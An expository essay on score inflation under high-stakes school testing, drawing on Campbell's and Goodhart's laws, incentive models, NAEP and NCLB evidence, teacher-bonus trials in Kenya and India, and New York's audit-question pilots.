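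*The "Teaching to the Test" Family of Fallacies* (Phelps, 2017) rejects the idea that high stakes inflate scores by leading teachers to teach to the test. Phelps blames cheating, and Atlanta shows that he could be right about a particular district. But the cheating that Jacob and Levitt found was much too rare to explain the results of the main audits.

In the district that Koretz, Linn and their colleagues studied, pupils who took both tests scored about seven months lower in mathematics on the unfamiliar test than on the familiar one. If cheating adds a full school year (ten months) to a class's scores, and 5% of classes cheat, the district's average rises by half a month. To raise it by seven months, 70% of classes would have to cheat.

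Cheating explains the long-running gap between state tests and NAEP even less well, because a constant level of cheating doesn't make scores rise from year to year. If cheating raises a class's average by half a standard deviation, the share of classes that cheat would have to grow by ten percentage points every two years to produce the average difference of 0.05 standard deviations.

The estimate of 4 to 5% is a minimum, and Jacob and Levitt's method would miss less obvious kinds of cheating. A teacher who looks at the test beforehand and gives lessons on its questions leaves no strange runs of answers. In Koretz's district, however, the results on the parallel form showed no sign of such lessons. Drilling old questions isn't cheating, and a New York teacher could have used all 12 of the state's published percentage questions without breaking any rule.

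## Why would pressure corrupt a measure?

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who wrote about how to evaluate government programs, predicted score inflation more than a decade before anyone measured it. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he made the argument now known as Campbell's law: the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to warp the very activity that it was supposed to track.

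Campbell's two claims, that pressure corrupts a measure and that it distorts the activity being measured, can each be true without the other. A teacher who secretly corrects students' answer sheets corrupts the scores but may have taught the same lessons as before. If a school cuts science to make room for mathematics, it distorts its teaching even if its mathematics scores remain accurate.

He thought both things happened with school tests. He accepted that achievement tests could be "valuable indicators of general school achievement" as long as teachers were doing "normal teaching aimed at general competence". Once scores became the goal, he wrote, the tests lost that value and the teaching got worse. He still favored measurement, and in the same paper he urged governments to run many more randomized experiments on their programs.

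Campbell's main example from schools was an experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors taught children who had fallen behind and earned more the more a child's test score rose. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to questions on the final test. They replied that everyone had agreed to define the goal as higher scores on that test. Campbell reported that most people thought this was scandalous but were still arguing about whether contractors could drill children on similar questions from other tests.

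### Nails, burglaries and body counts

Campbell found the same problem in Soviet factories. When planners judged a nail factory by the weight of its output, it made the largest nails, and when they counted nails, it made the smallest. When they used money value, factories kept making a single product because retooling would have stopped production. Each figure had been a useful summary of productivity before it became the target.

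Some American police departments judged themselves by their clearance rate, the share of reported crimes they solved, and this corrupted both the statistic and the justice system. Officers could raise the rate by not recording a complaint until they had solved the crime. They could also offer a burglar caught in the act a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and he got a better deal the more he admitted. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, whose research Campbell was using, believed that some burglars confessed to crimes they hadn't committed.

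When an employment office rated its staff by the number of people they interviewed, the interviews became quick and ineffective. When an office counted job placements instead, staff concentrated on the people who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. The Texas teachers similarly concentrated on pupils just below the pass mark.

During the Vietnam War, the US military introduced the body count because its earlier estimates of enemy casualties were too high to be believed. Counting only the bodies left on the battlefield was meant to be more cautious and easier to verify. But commanders also judged units by the count, which gave soldiers a reason to produce bodies. Campbell blamed this incentive for the massacre of civilians at My Lai, though that is a strong claim about the effect of one statistic.

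Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He had also chosen cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often indicators stay accurate under pressure. He named two that seemed fairly resistant, the census and the cost-of-living index, and said researchers should find out why. He noted that in Chicago, people trusted the census more than the vote count, although elections had far more safeguards against fraud. He thought this was because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had made little use of the census until recently. On that account, the census was reliable partly because nobody had much reason to corrupt it.

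He concluded that researchers should evaluate policies and not the people who carry them out, because administrators who fear for their careers can sabotage an evaluation. American school accountability systems instead used test results to evaluate schools, and later individual teachers.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, often treated as the same idea as Campbell's law, began as a narrower point about monetary policy. The British economist Charles Goodhart explains its origin in an account reposted online as *Goodhart’s law* (2018). In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation by controlling the money supply. Of the several ways to measure it, each country tended to target the one that had had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen.

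Some disappointment was likely anyway, because the oil shock had disrupted every economy and a measure picked for its excellent record probably owed some of that record to luck. But neither explains why the chosen measures did worse than the rest. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and was surprised when people took it seriously.

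Goodhart's law is about a relationship between two things, such as money and inflation. The relationship can fail even if nobody miscounts the money or behaves badly. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the relationship may have been real but depended on the institutions of the time. Similarly, the forty-word vocabulary test is a good guide to pupils' wider vocabulary only if nobody drills the forty words.

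Goodhart also points out that the authorities who set a target may overlook manipulation so that they can claim to have met it. This applies to education officials as well as central bankers. Officials in a state that introduced a testing program have reason to announce rising scores and dismiss doubts about them, as Kentucky's did.

The version most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her paper on audits of British universities, *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), restates an idea she took from the scholar Keith Hoskin. Her wording is catchier than Goodhart's but too strong. American state tests have been targets for decades, and although they exaggerate progress, they still help show which states are improving most.

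Neither Campbell nor Goodhart said how much a measure deteriorates, how fast, or under what conditions. Kentucky's scores on its state reading test rose sharply in the early 1990s without any gain on NAEP. More recently, the average state's scores on its own tests have risen only slightly faster than its NAEP scores. Campbell's law is compatible with both results, so it is little help in predicting what will happen in a particular school system. To predict that, we need to know what teachers can do to raise scores and how much effort and risk that involves.

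### When only some of the work counts

Economists had long studied how employers should pay workers whose effort they can't observe. In the standard model, the worker has one task, and the main drawback of performance pay is that it makes income depend partly on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Rewards then affect both how hard the worker tries and which tasks the worker spends time on.

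One of their main examples was a controversy at the time over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the test. The standard model can produce only the supporters' prediction, because it assumes that a teacher has a single task and therefore no other task to neglect.

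In the 1991 model, the teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the test measures, and higher-order thinking, which it doesn't. The best reward for test results depends on whether the two kinds of teaching compete. If doing more of one makes the other more tiring, economists call them substitutes. If it makes the other easier, they are complements. Leaving aside the problem of luck, Holmstrom and Milgrom's result is:

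Best reward = value of basic skills − (value of higher-order thinking × amount displaced)

The values are what an extra unit of each kind of teaching is worth to the employer, and the last term is how much higher-order teaching the teacher gives up for each extra unit of basic skills. If both kinds are worth 1 and each unit of basic skills displaces half a unit of higher-order teaching, the best reward is 0.5. If higher-order teaching is worth 3 instead, the best reward is −0.5, so rewarding scores at all does more harm than good. If the two are complements, teaching more basic skills leads the teacher to do more higher-order teaching too, so the displacement is negative and the best reward is more than the basic skills are worth. Unreliable scores are another reason to weaken the reward, because teachers dislike having their pay depend on luck.

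Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe conditions in which an employer should pay a fixed wage even though some of the work can be measured well. In their example, a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. The builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how it is divided among tasks. Any bonus for punctuality would then draw all the builder's effort away from the qualities the homeowner can't measure. The result is this extreme because the model assumes that the job is worthless without those qualities and that an hour on one task is exactly as tiring as an hour on another. Few jobs fit these assumptions exactly, but the example shows why an employer might refuse to use an accurate measure.

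Holmström (2016) returned to this point in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. He warned that a measure can be accurate and still be a poor basis for rewards if it covers only part of what matters. A more reliable mathematics test therefore wouldn't solve the problem of neglected science.

The lecture also covers a case, based on work by the economist George Baker, in which the second activity raises the measured result but is worth nothing. Holmström calls this manipulation. At the bank Wells Fargo, for example, branch managers under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without their customers' knowledge, which improved the sales figures but brought in hardly any profit. Reallocation in schools resembles the 1991 model, because pupils do learn the extra material, while coaching and cheating are closer to manipulation.

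Holmström argues that even without cash bonuses, people who want promotion or their superiors' approval will neglect unmeasured work in much the same way. This may help explain the results in the district Koretz and his colleagues studied, which published scores but imposed no formal sanctions.

### When do higher stakes reduce learning?

A small example shows how the same pressure can help pupils in one district and harm them in another. A teacher chooses an amount of general teaching, g, and an amount of test preparation, p. Pupils learn only from general teaching, so learning equals g. Preparation raises the score without adding to learning:

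Score = g + ap

The number a is how many points a unit of preparation adds, given that a unit of teaching adds one point. It would be high for a test that repeats its questions every year and low for one that is hard to predict.

The teacher's effort has a cost of (g² + p² + gp)/2. The squares mean that each extra unit is more tiring than the last, and the gp term makes teaching and preparation substitutes. The teacher values each unit of learning at 1, with or without pressure, and each point on the test at b, which represents the stakes. The teacher therefore picks the g and p, neither below zero, that give the largest value of:

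g + b(g + ap) − (g² + p² + gp)/2

| Stakes (b) | Payoff to preparation (a) | Preparation (p) | Learning (g) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 8.67 |

With no stakes, the teacher does no test preparation, and learning and the score are both 1. Suppose the stakes rise to 1. If an hour of preparation raises the score no more than an hour of teaching, the teacher responds only by teaching more, so learning doubles and the score is accurate. If preparation raises the score twice as much as teaching, learning still rises by a third, but the score quadruples. If it raises the score three times as much, learning falls by a third, and the score is more than eight times its no-stakes level. An official who ranked three such high-stakes districts by score would put them in exactly the reverse order of their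 learning.

We can see why by solving for the teacher's best choice. Whenever the teacher does some of both activities, learning is:

g = (4/3) × (1 + b − ab/2)

Raising the stakes by one unit therefore changes learning by (4/3) × (1 − a/2), which is positive if a is below 2 and negative if it is above 2. Stakes reward teaching as well as preparation, because pupils who know more score higher. But if preparation raises scores enough, higher stakes draw so much time and energy away from teaching that learning falls.

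Even when a is 3, mild pressure increases learning. The teacher doesn't start preparing pupils for the test until b passes 0.2, and by then learning has risen to 1.2. At b = 0.5, learning has fallen back to its starting value of 1, although the score has reached 4. With any more pressure, pupils learn less than they would have with no stakes. A state that saw good results from modest pressure could therefore do harm by adding more.

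The outcome also depends on how much preparation interferes with teaching. If we drop the gp term from the cost, so that preparation doesn't make teaching more tiring, and keep a = 3 and b = 1, the teacher chooses g = 2 and p = 3. The score rises from 1 to 11, mostly from inflation, but learning also doubles. An audit that finds severe inflation therefore doesn't show that pupils learned less than they would have without the stakes.

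These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured *a* for a real test. The example also assumes that every unit of preparation adds the same number of points, while real teachers probably run out of easy ways to raise scores. Still, it adds a condition that Campbell left out. Pressure does the most damage when preparation raises scores a lot compared with teaching and replaces it.

### Can one test measure pupils and motivate teachers?

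Test designers have some control over how much preparation raises scores, but they also have reasons to keep their tests predictable. Education officials want one test both to track achievement and to push teachers to teach well. In *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, the economist Derek Neal (2013) argues that the features needed to track achievement, including predictability, undermine the test's use as an incentive for good teaching.

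Neal asks how anyone could tell whether Chicago's fifth-graders knew more mathematics in 2012 than in 2011. If the tests in both years used only questions that no pupil had seen, a higher average in 2012 could mean either that pupils had improved or that the questions were easier. To tell which, the testing agency needs to know how hard at least some of the questions are, and it can learn this only by giving them to pupils first, on an earlier test or in a trial.

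Many testing programs therefore repeat a fifth or more of the previous year's questions as anchor items. Agencies choose these items to resemble the rest of the test, so an old test is excellent practice.

Even an agency that repeats very few questions has reason to make new ones similar to old ones. Most large testing programs use item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate a pupil's chance of answering a question correctly from the pupil's level and the question's characteristics. The models assume that a stronger pupil has a better chance than a weaker one on every question. Agencies try out new questions and tend to drop those that don't fit the models. Once question writers find a format that passes these trials, they have good reason to reuse it, and teachers can learn to recognise it.

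Agencies also write detailed guidelines for their question writers, so that tests from different years cover the standards in the same way. Neal doubts that an agency can keep these guidelines secret when the stakes are high, because teachers and test preparation companies can infer much of their content from past tests.

He supports this with results from the exam that American accountants take to qualify. The pass rate on the regulation section rose from just over 40% in 2005 to over 50% in 2010, while the section's content and format stayed roughly the same. In 2011 the examiners changed the format but made no significant change to the content, and the pass rate fell by more than a tenth. It partly recovered the next year. The examiners maintained that the exam was equally hard to pass throughout. Neal argues that preparation companies had learned to coach for the old format and had to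 start again when it changed.

That explanation is plausible, but the other three sections don't support it well. They changed format in the same year and added new content, yet their pass rates fell less, by roughly 5% in two and under 1% in the third. Candidates also choose when to sit the exam, and some well-prepared ones may have hurried to take it before the change.

Coaching does less harm on a licensing exam than on a school accountability test. If the strongest accounting candidates are also the best at learning test-taking tricks, a licensing exam can still identify them after everyone has been coached, and the wasted time is a one-off loss. A state uses an accountability test to influence everyday teaching. If teachers respond by spending lessons on tricks, the test undermines the teaching it was meant to improve, and pupils lose lesson time every year.

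Neal concludes that, with current methods, no single test can serve both purposes. His argument supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because predictable questions make preparation more worthwhile, but the damage depends on how much more. An agency can make its questions less predictable, but this makes comparisons between years less reliable. Neal would avoid that compromise by using a separate test for each purpose.

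## Does test-based accountability also produce real learning?

Supporters of test-based accountability can accept nearly all the evidence on inflation and still think the policy works. If scores rise by 0.40 standard deviations on a state's test and by 0.10 on NAEP, they will say the 0.10 is real learning that wouldn't have happened without the pressure. An audit can't show whether they are right, because pupils might have gained the 0.10 anyway. To find out, researchers have to compare low-stakes test scores between places with and without accountability.

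*Test-Based Accountability* (Loveless, 2005) summarizes the supporters' theory, in which a state decides what pupils should learn, tests whether they have learned it, and attaches consequences to the results. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2009) explains the economic reasoning. Parents and voters can't easily watch what happens in classrooms, and the people who run schools may have different priorities. Supporters believe that many schools, especially those with the most vulnerable pupils, have lost focus as a result, and that rewards and penalties would restore it.

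### The state systems of the 1990s

States adopted accountability at different times in the 1990s, so researchers could compare early adopters with the rest. In 2002 Audrey Amrein and David Berliner of Arizona State University looked at 28 states with high-stakes tests and found no clear academic gains. They also found that dropout rates had risen relative to the national trend in the 16 states with exit exams. Loveless reports that other researchers attacked their methods, because Amrein and Berliner had compared these states with the national average instead of with states that had no high-stakes tests. They also had not allowed for changes in the pupil population or checked whether the differences could be due to chance.

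Loeb and Carnoy (2004), in *Does external accountability affect student outcomes?*, rated the strength of each state's accountability system from zero to five. Between 1996 and 2000, eighth-graders in states with the strongest systems gained significantly more on NAEP mathematics than those in states with weak systems or none. States with stronger systems did not hold back significantly more pupils, and their high school completion rates were not significantly lower.

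According to Loveless, states whose systems were two points higher on the scale saw the share of pupils reaching NAEP's "basic" level improve by about half a standard deviation more. This is a smaller gain than half a standard deviation in individual pupils' scores would be. Each state contributes a single percentage to the calculation, so the standard deviation must describe differences between states, which are much smaller than differences between pupils.

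*Does School Accountability Lead to Improved Student Performance?* (Hanushek and Raymond, 2004) tested whether publishing results was enough, by comparing states that only issued a report card on each school with states that also attached consequences. For each state, Hanushek and Raymond compared fourth-graders' NAEP scores with eighth-graders' scores four years later, which roughly follows one cohort. They did this for two periods in each subject to allow for each state's usual rate of progress. Consequences added about 3.4 NAEP points to a cohort's growth. Report cards added 0.7, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

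In states that also reported results by race, the estimated benefit was about 6.6 points for Hispanic pupils, 3.6 for white pupils and 1.2 for black pupils, so black pupils fell further behind white pupils. Hanushek and Raymond describe the white pupils' gain as 0.22 standard deviations, but they too used the spread of group averages rather than individual scores. Dee and Jacob's figures imply a standard deviation of about 37 points for individual eighth-graders' mathematics scores, which would make the gain about 0.10 standard deviations.

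The finding that publicity achieves little is less certain than the one about consequences. In an earlier analysis, which Loveless describes, Raymond and Hanushek found that scores rose by 1.6% in states with consequences and by 1.2% in states with only report cards, a difference that could be due to chance. If that later finding is right, publicity may be enough to inflate scores without improving teaching much. The district that Koretz and his colleagues studied in 1990 had serious score inflation without formal sanctions.

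### What No Child Left Behind changed

The No Child Left Behind Act applied to every state at once, so no states without accountability remained for comparison. Dee and Jacob instead used states that already had similar systems, where the law changed little. They estimated each state's trend from NAEP results before the law and measured how far later scores departed from it. They then compared the departures in states that were new to accountability with those in states that already had it. For example, if scores ended up 12 points above trend in the first group and 5 points above trend in the second, the estimated effect would be 7 points.

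By 2007, fourth-grade mathematics scores in states with no accountability system before NCLB had risen by about 7.2 points, or 0.23 standard deviations, relative to states that had adopted one in 1997. In *Evaluating NCLB* (2010), a shorter account of the study, Dee and Jacob compare this with the roughly 12 points pupils normally gain in a year. The estimate for eighth-grade mathematics was 0.10 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance. They found no effect on reading in either grade.

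The mathematics gains look broader than test preparation alone would produce. Fourth-graders improved in all five NAEP topics, from 0.16 standard deviations in measurement to 0.26 in both algebra and number. Weak pupils gained most, with scores rising 0.29 at the 10th percentile, but scores at the 90th percentile rose too, by 0.17. In Chicago, however, the same law had done little for the weakest pupils, so schools in some places may have neglected them despite the national gains.

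Many critics had feared that schools would neglect science. Dee and Jacob found no significant effect on NAEP science scores and could rule out changes larger than about 0.10 standard deviations. A smaller loss is possible, and they had few years of science results.

The size of the mathematics effect depends on how the researchers classify states and when they assume the law took effect. A simple split between states with and without earlier accountability gives 0.15. Leaving out states that adopted accountability just before the law raises the estimate to 0.26. Assuming that the law took effect in 2003–04 instead of 2002–03 lowers it to 0.09. All these estimates are positive, but 0.23 is near the top of the range.

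To check whether something else had changed in the newly accountable states at the same time, Dee and Jacob applied their method to poverty and household income, which the law should not have affected. They found no effect on either.

The reading result is harder to trust, because fourth-grade scores had moved too erratically before the law to project a trend from them. Dee and Jacob tried other methods and still found no benefit. In eighth grade, reading scores for black and low-income pupils appeared to fall, which they couldn't explain and thought might be chance. They suggest that some material may respond more readily to teaching. Children also pick up much of their vocabulary and general knowledge outside school, so pressure on schools may do less for reading.

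It is less clear whether stricter accountability works better once every state has some. *Are More Stringent NCLB State Accountability Systems Associated with Better Student Outcomes?* compared the strictness of states' systems in 2003 with their NAEP results in 2003 and 2005 and found inconsistent links across grades and subjects. In a later report, Martin Carnoy found that pupils in states with stronger systems did better in eighth-grade mathematics in both 1992–2003 and 2003–2013. EdTrust, an advocacy group that welcomed this result, cautioned that his definition of a strong system was open to debate and that he had looked at only one grade and subject.

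### College and earnings in Texas

Most parents care more about what happens to their children after they leave school than about NAEP scores. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) linked the school records of about 888,000 Texas pupils to their later college and earnings records in the state. The pupils entered ninth grade between 1995 and 1999.

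Texas rated each high school on its lowest pass rate in the tenth-grade exams, across all subjects and all sizeable groups of pupils. To avoid the lowest rating, "Low-Performing", a school needed a pass rate of 25% in 1995, rising by five percentage points a year to 50% in 2000. The second-highest rating, "Recognized", required 70% at first and 80% by 1998. Because the thresholds rose, a school could be safe with one year's intake and at risk with a later one. Deming and colleagues predicted each school's risk from its pupils' backgrounds and eighth-grade scores, then compared different intakes at the same school.

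Nearly all the long-run effects were on pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam. The table compares their outcomes with those of similar pupils at the same school in years when its rating was not in doubt.

| Outcome | School at risk of "Low-Performing" | School close to "Recognized" |
|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade mathematics on time | +4.7 percentage points | No clear change |
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
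| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Annual earnings at about 25 | +$298 | −$748 |

Only about 10% of these pupils attended a four-year college, so a change of nearly two percentage points is large for them. They earned about $14,000 a year on average at 25, so the gain is about 2% of their earnings and the loss about 5%.

Deming and colleagues think each kind of school took the easiest route to a better rating. Schools at risk of the lowest rating were mostly large and poor, with many pupils who might fail, so they could avoid it only by raising the results of many pupils. Their pupils took more mathematics courses, including some well beyond the level of the exam. When the researchers controlled for this extra coursework, the effects on degrees and earnings fell almost to zero, which suggests the courses explain most of the benefit.

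Schools close to the higher rating were smaller and better off, and a few pupils could decide the result. There, low-scoring pupils were 2.4 percentage points more likely than usual to enter special education between eighth and tenth grade, which more than doubled the normal rate. Their scores then didn't count, and they no longer had to pass the exam to graduate. They also took fewer mathematics courses. The change in low scorers' mathematics scores was too small to distinguish from zero, so the harm barely showed in test results.

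These results show that pressure can help pupils even in a state whose scores are inflated. Scores on the Texas state test, TAAS, were rising much faster than NAEP scores in the same years. The results don't show whether Texas pupils were better off than they would have been with no accountability, because every school in the study belonged to the same system.

### Two trials of teacher bonuses

Researchers can be more confident about causes when they assign incentives at random. Two trials that did this with teacher bonuses reached nearly opposite results.

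*Teacher Incentives*, by Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, studied 100 rural primary schools in Kenya, half of which took part in a two-year prize program. Teachers won prizes if their school did especially well, or improved especially fast, on the government's district exams. Pupils who missed the exams counted against the school. Scores rose on the exams that determined the prizes but not on other exams. More pupils took the exams, but dropout did not fall.

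*Teacher Incentives* (2003), NBER's summary of the study, reports that teachers didn't come to work more often, set more homework or change how they taught, but they did hold more test preparation sessions. The gains disappeared after the program ended, so the program appears to have produced little besides coaching.

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a larger trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, with 500 rural government schools and about 55,000 pupils. The trial had five groups, according to a 2009 post, also titled *Teacher Performance Pay*, on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Teachers earned bonuses individually in one group and collectively in another. A third group of schools received a cash grant, a fourth an extra teacher, and the fifth nothing.

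After two years, pupils in the schools with bonuses were ahead of the comparison group by 0.28 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.16 in language, according to J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomized trials. They did better both on questions they could answer by rote and on questions that tested understanding. They were also ahead in science and social studies, which earned teachers no bonus. Bonuses raised scores more than similar spending on grants or extra teachers did.

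The gains also grew with time. *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan, 2011) found that pupils who spent all five years of primary school under individual teacher bonuses were ahead by 0.54 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.35 in language.

The questions on understanding were part of the test that determined the bonuses, so they weren't an audit in the usual sense. The results in science and social studies are better evidence that the gains were general. Better reading probably helped pupils in those subjects, but inflated reading scores would not have.

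Bonus size doesn't explain why the trials turned out so differently. Kenyan prizes were worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary, or about 2% to 4% of a year's, and the average Indian bonus was 3% of annual pay. Better attendance doesn't explain it either, because Indian teachers were absent as often as before, but they reported holding more extra classes and assigning more homework.

The Kenyan program's being temporary does not fully explain why its results differed from India's. Teachers who expect a program to end soon have little reason to build lasting knowledge, but the Indian schools learned only after the first year that their program would continue. *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries*, an early report on the Indian trial, shows gains of 0.19 in mathematics and 0.12 in language in that first year.

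The tests differed more. Kenyan teachers were preparing pupils for ordinary government exams, whose format they knew well. In India an independent organisation ran the tests, and the researchers deliberately included questions that rote practice would not help with. Teachers there probably had less to gain from drilling pupils.

The bonus formulas differed too. Kenyan schools competed for a limited number of prizes, so a school with little chance of winning had little reason to try. Indian teachers could earn 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement in their pupils' average score beyond the first five, regardless of how other schools did. Because the formula used the average, teachers also couldn't do well just by helping pupils near a pass mark. The difference in tests seems the most likely explanation, but two trials in different countries can't separate its effect from that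 of the formulas.

### How much is the benefit worth?

In 2011, a National Research Council committee that included both Koretz and Loeb published *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education*. The committee relied on low-stakes tests where it could, and judged the benefits of incentive programs to be small in general and effectively zero for several programs. School-level incentives like those of No Child Left Behind had some of the largest effects, about 0.08 standard deviations, mainly in elementary school mathematics. High school exit exams lowered the graduation rate by about two percentage points without raising achievement. The committee recommended more experiments with better-designed incentives.

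Dee and Jacob's effect of 0.23 is for one grade and subject, so it doesn't conflict with an effect of 0.08. Their four main estimates also average about 0.08 if we count both reading results as zero. An effect of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

Eric Hanushek objected in Education Next that the committee had understated the value of its own findings, because even a small improvement is valuable when it reaches a whole country's pupils at little cost. Koretz accepts in *The Testing Charade* that younger pupils' mathematics probably improved, but thinks the gain was too small to justify the time schools lost to test preparation and the cheating that followed. The two agree fairly closely on the size of the gain and disagree mainly on how much harm the side effects did, which researchers have measured much less well.

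People also disagree about whether a change in teaching counts as harm. Loveless points out that some call it narrowing the curriculum, while others call it focusing on what matters. He cites a Kentucky study in which fourth-grade teachers spent about four more hours a week on the subjects the state tested in fourth grade, and fifth-grade teachers spent almost six more on those it tested in fifth. In Florida, 78 schools were threatened with vouchers that would let their pupils leave, and all of them raised their writing results to a passing level within a year. Educators there regarded writing as the easiest subject to improve quickly. The schools may have taught something useful, but they seem to have chosen writing partly because it would raise their rating fast.

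More recent debate concerns why NAEP scores stopped rising after 2013. Some supporters blame the loosening of federal pressure, which began with the 2011 waivers. The timing fits, but smartphones spread and many school budgets shrank in roughly the same years, and nobody has separated these causes as carefully as Dee and Jacob isolated the effect of the original law.

Ho and Polikoff explain why test scores can't easily settle such disputes. A low score may mean that a school isn't trying hard enough, which would be a reason to raise the stakes. It may also mean that the school lacks the money, staff or training to do better, in which case higher stakes would punish people for something they can't change. The score doesn't distinguish between the two, so officials can cite it to demand more effort and schools can cite it to demand more help.

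## Can a testing system be built that limits inflation?

In the first three years of New York State's testing program, the average score on its eighth-grade mathematics test rose nearly seven times as much as the state's NAEP score over about the same period. The state's education commissioner and the head of its Board of Regents said publicly that the results were misleading and promised less predictable tests. They also let researchers put experimental questions into the state's tests. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports the findings.

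### Putting the audit inside the test

The experiment tried a design that Koretz and Béguin had proposed in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (2010). A self-monitoring assessment is a high-stakes test that contains some audit questions. These cover the same subject as the ordinary questions but break the patterns that teachers have learned to expect. If a state's questions on Pythagoras's theorem always use triangles with whole-number sides, an audit question might have an answer that isn't a whole number and let pupils use a calculator. Another might cover a topic in the state's standards that its tests always skip.

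This design avoids several problems with using NAEP as the check. The same pupils answer both kinds of question on the same day, so differences in motivation or in who sat the test are much less likely to explain a gap. States would also get results every year and could compare groups of schools.

Audit questions may be harder than ordinary ones, so the researcher needs to know how pupils did on them before teachers had adapted to the test. Suppose that in the first year pupils get 60% of the ordinary questions right and 50% of the audit questions. Three years later they get 75% and 54%, gains of 15 and 4 points, so 11 points of the gain on ordinary questions did not carry over to the audit questions. In practice, Koretz and Béguin would use a statistical model to estimate each question's difficulty in the first year, then check whether the repeated ordinary questions had become easier relative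 to the audit questions.

If the state adds audit questions later, nobody knows how large the gap between ordinary and audit scores would have been without inflation, so researchers can only compare schools. Suppose one group of schools scores 75% on ordinary questions and 54% on audit questions, and another scores 70% and 56%. The gaps are 21 and 14 points, so inflation is probably 7 points higher in the first group. But if audit questions are naturally 10 points harder, inflation is 11 points in the first group and 4 in the second. If they are 14 points harder, inflation is 7 points in the first group and zero in the second.

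Koretz and Béguin describe five versions of the design:

| When audit questions enter the test | What they can measure | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| In the first year, with the same ones every year | Total inflation | Designers must guess which patterns teachers will exploit, and teachers may learn the audit questions |
| In the first year, then in rotating sets | Total inflation | Designers must still guess, and need more questions |
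| After a few years | Differences in inflation between groups of schools | There is no uninflated starting point |
| Some in the first year and more later | Total inflation, if the first set stays uninflated | The test gets longer |
| After a few years, with a trial on pupils elsewhere | Total inflation | Schools elsewhere must agree to help, and their pupils may not try |

If pupils in a trial elsewhere made little effort, inflation would look smaller than it is. In one high school field test that Koretz and Béguin knew of, most pupils left the difficult written questions blank. If pupils skip the audit questions because they look hard, researchers will overestimate how hard those questions are and attribute too much of the gap in the high-stakes state to difficulty rather than inflation.

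### The New York pilots

New York's tests were already several years old, so Koretz and colleagues could look only for differences between pupils. They expected the gap between scores on ordinary and audit questions to be largest where earlier research had found the most test preparation. They focused on pupils who had scored up to three marks below the "Proficient" cutoff the year before, because teachers had the most to gain from coaching them.

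They ran three studies in fourth-, seventh- and eighth-grade mathematics. In one, they placed six audit questions in each version of a separate trial test that didn't count. In another, they placed up to four in each version of the real test, in slots the state used to try out new questions. The third used questions the state itself had added on standards it had never tested.

Several things made it hard for the studies to find anything:

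- A score based on four or six questions is noisy. Subtracting it from the main score makes this worse, because it removes what the two scores have in common and leaves mostly error.
- Pupils had little reason to try hard on the trial test, and few took each version.
- Many audit questions differed only slightly from ordinary ones, because the researchers wanted to avoid irrelevant differences in difficulty. Coaching for the ordinary questions may therefore have helped with the audit questions too.

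Their main results cover only versions in which the difference between the two scores had a reliability of at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfect consistency). That threshold is extremely low, yet many of the versions for older pupils fell below it. The researchers also analyzed the excluded versions, but found few significant results and reported them in a supplement.

Fourth grade gave the best results. Seven of its eight versions passed, and in all seven the gap was significantly larger for pupils just below the cutoff. Poorer pupils also had a larger gap in the study that used the state's own new questions, though the effect was about a third as large.

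Some of the fourth-grade pattern could arise without coaching. The audit questions were harder, and a pupil who gets nearly everything right can't show a large gap, so pupils just below the cutoff might have a larger gap than top pupils. For example, a strong pupil might drop from 95% to 90% on the audit questions, while a middling pupil drops from 70% to 55%.

In most of the seventh-grade versions, pupils found the audit questions hardly any harder than the ordinary ones, which suggests that the audit questions weren't working as intended. They also failed in one of the older grades, possibly because the state seems to have kept its promise to make the ordinary test less predictable, so the two kinds of question no longer differed enough.

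The pilots show that hidden audit questions can detect a pattern consistent with inflation, but they don't provide a method a state could use routinely. A state would need more audit questions per pupil and better evidence about what makes an audit question work. Even then, Koretz thinks the results might be too unreliable to judge a single school.

### Less predictable tests

Koretz compares two ways of testing whether pupils can find the volume of a box. Massachusetts tenth-graders were given the formula, and the box in the question was generally full, so they only had to put in the numbers and multiply. Singapore's sixth-graders had to remember the formula and apply it to partly filled boxes of different sizes. A teacher could easily drill pupils on the Massachusetts version. If the state varied its questions as Singapore did, the best preparation would be to teach volume properly.

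Making a whole test less predictable means varying both the topics and how questions present them. Officials first have to agree on what pupils should be able to do, because otherwise nobody can say whether an unfamiliar question is fair.

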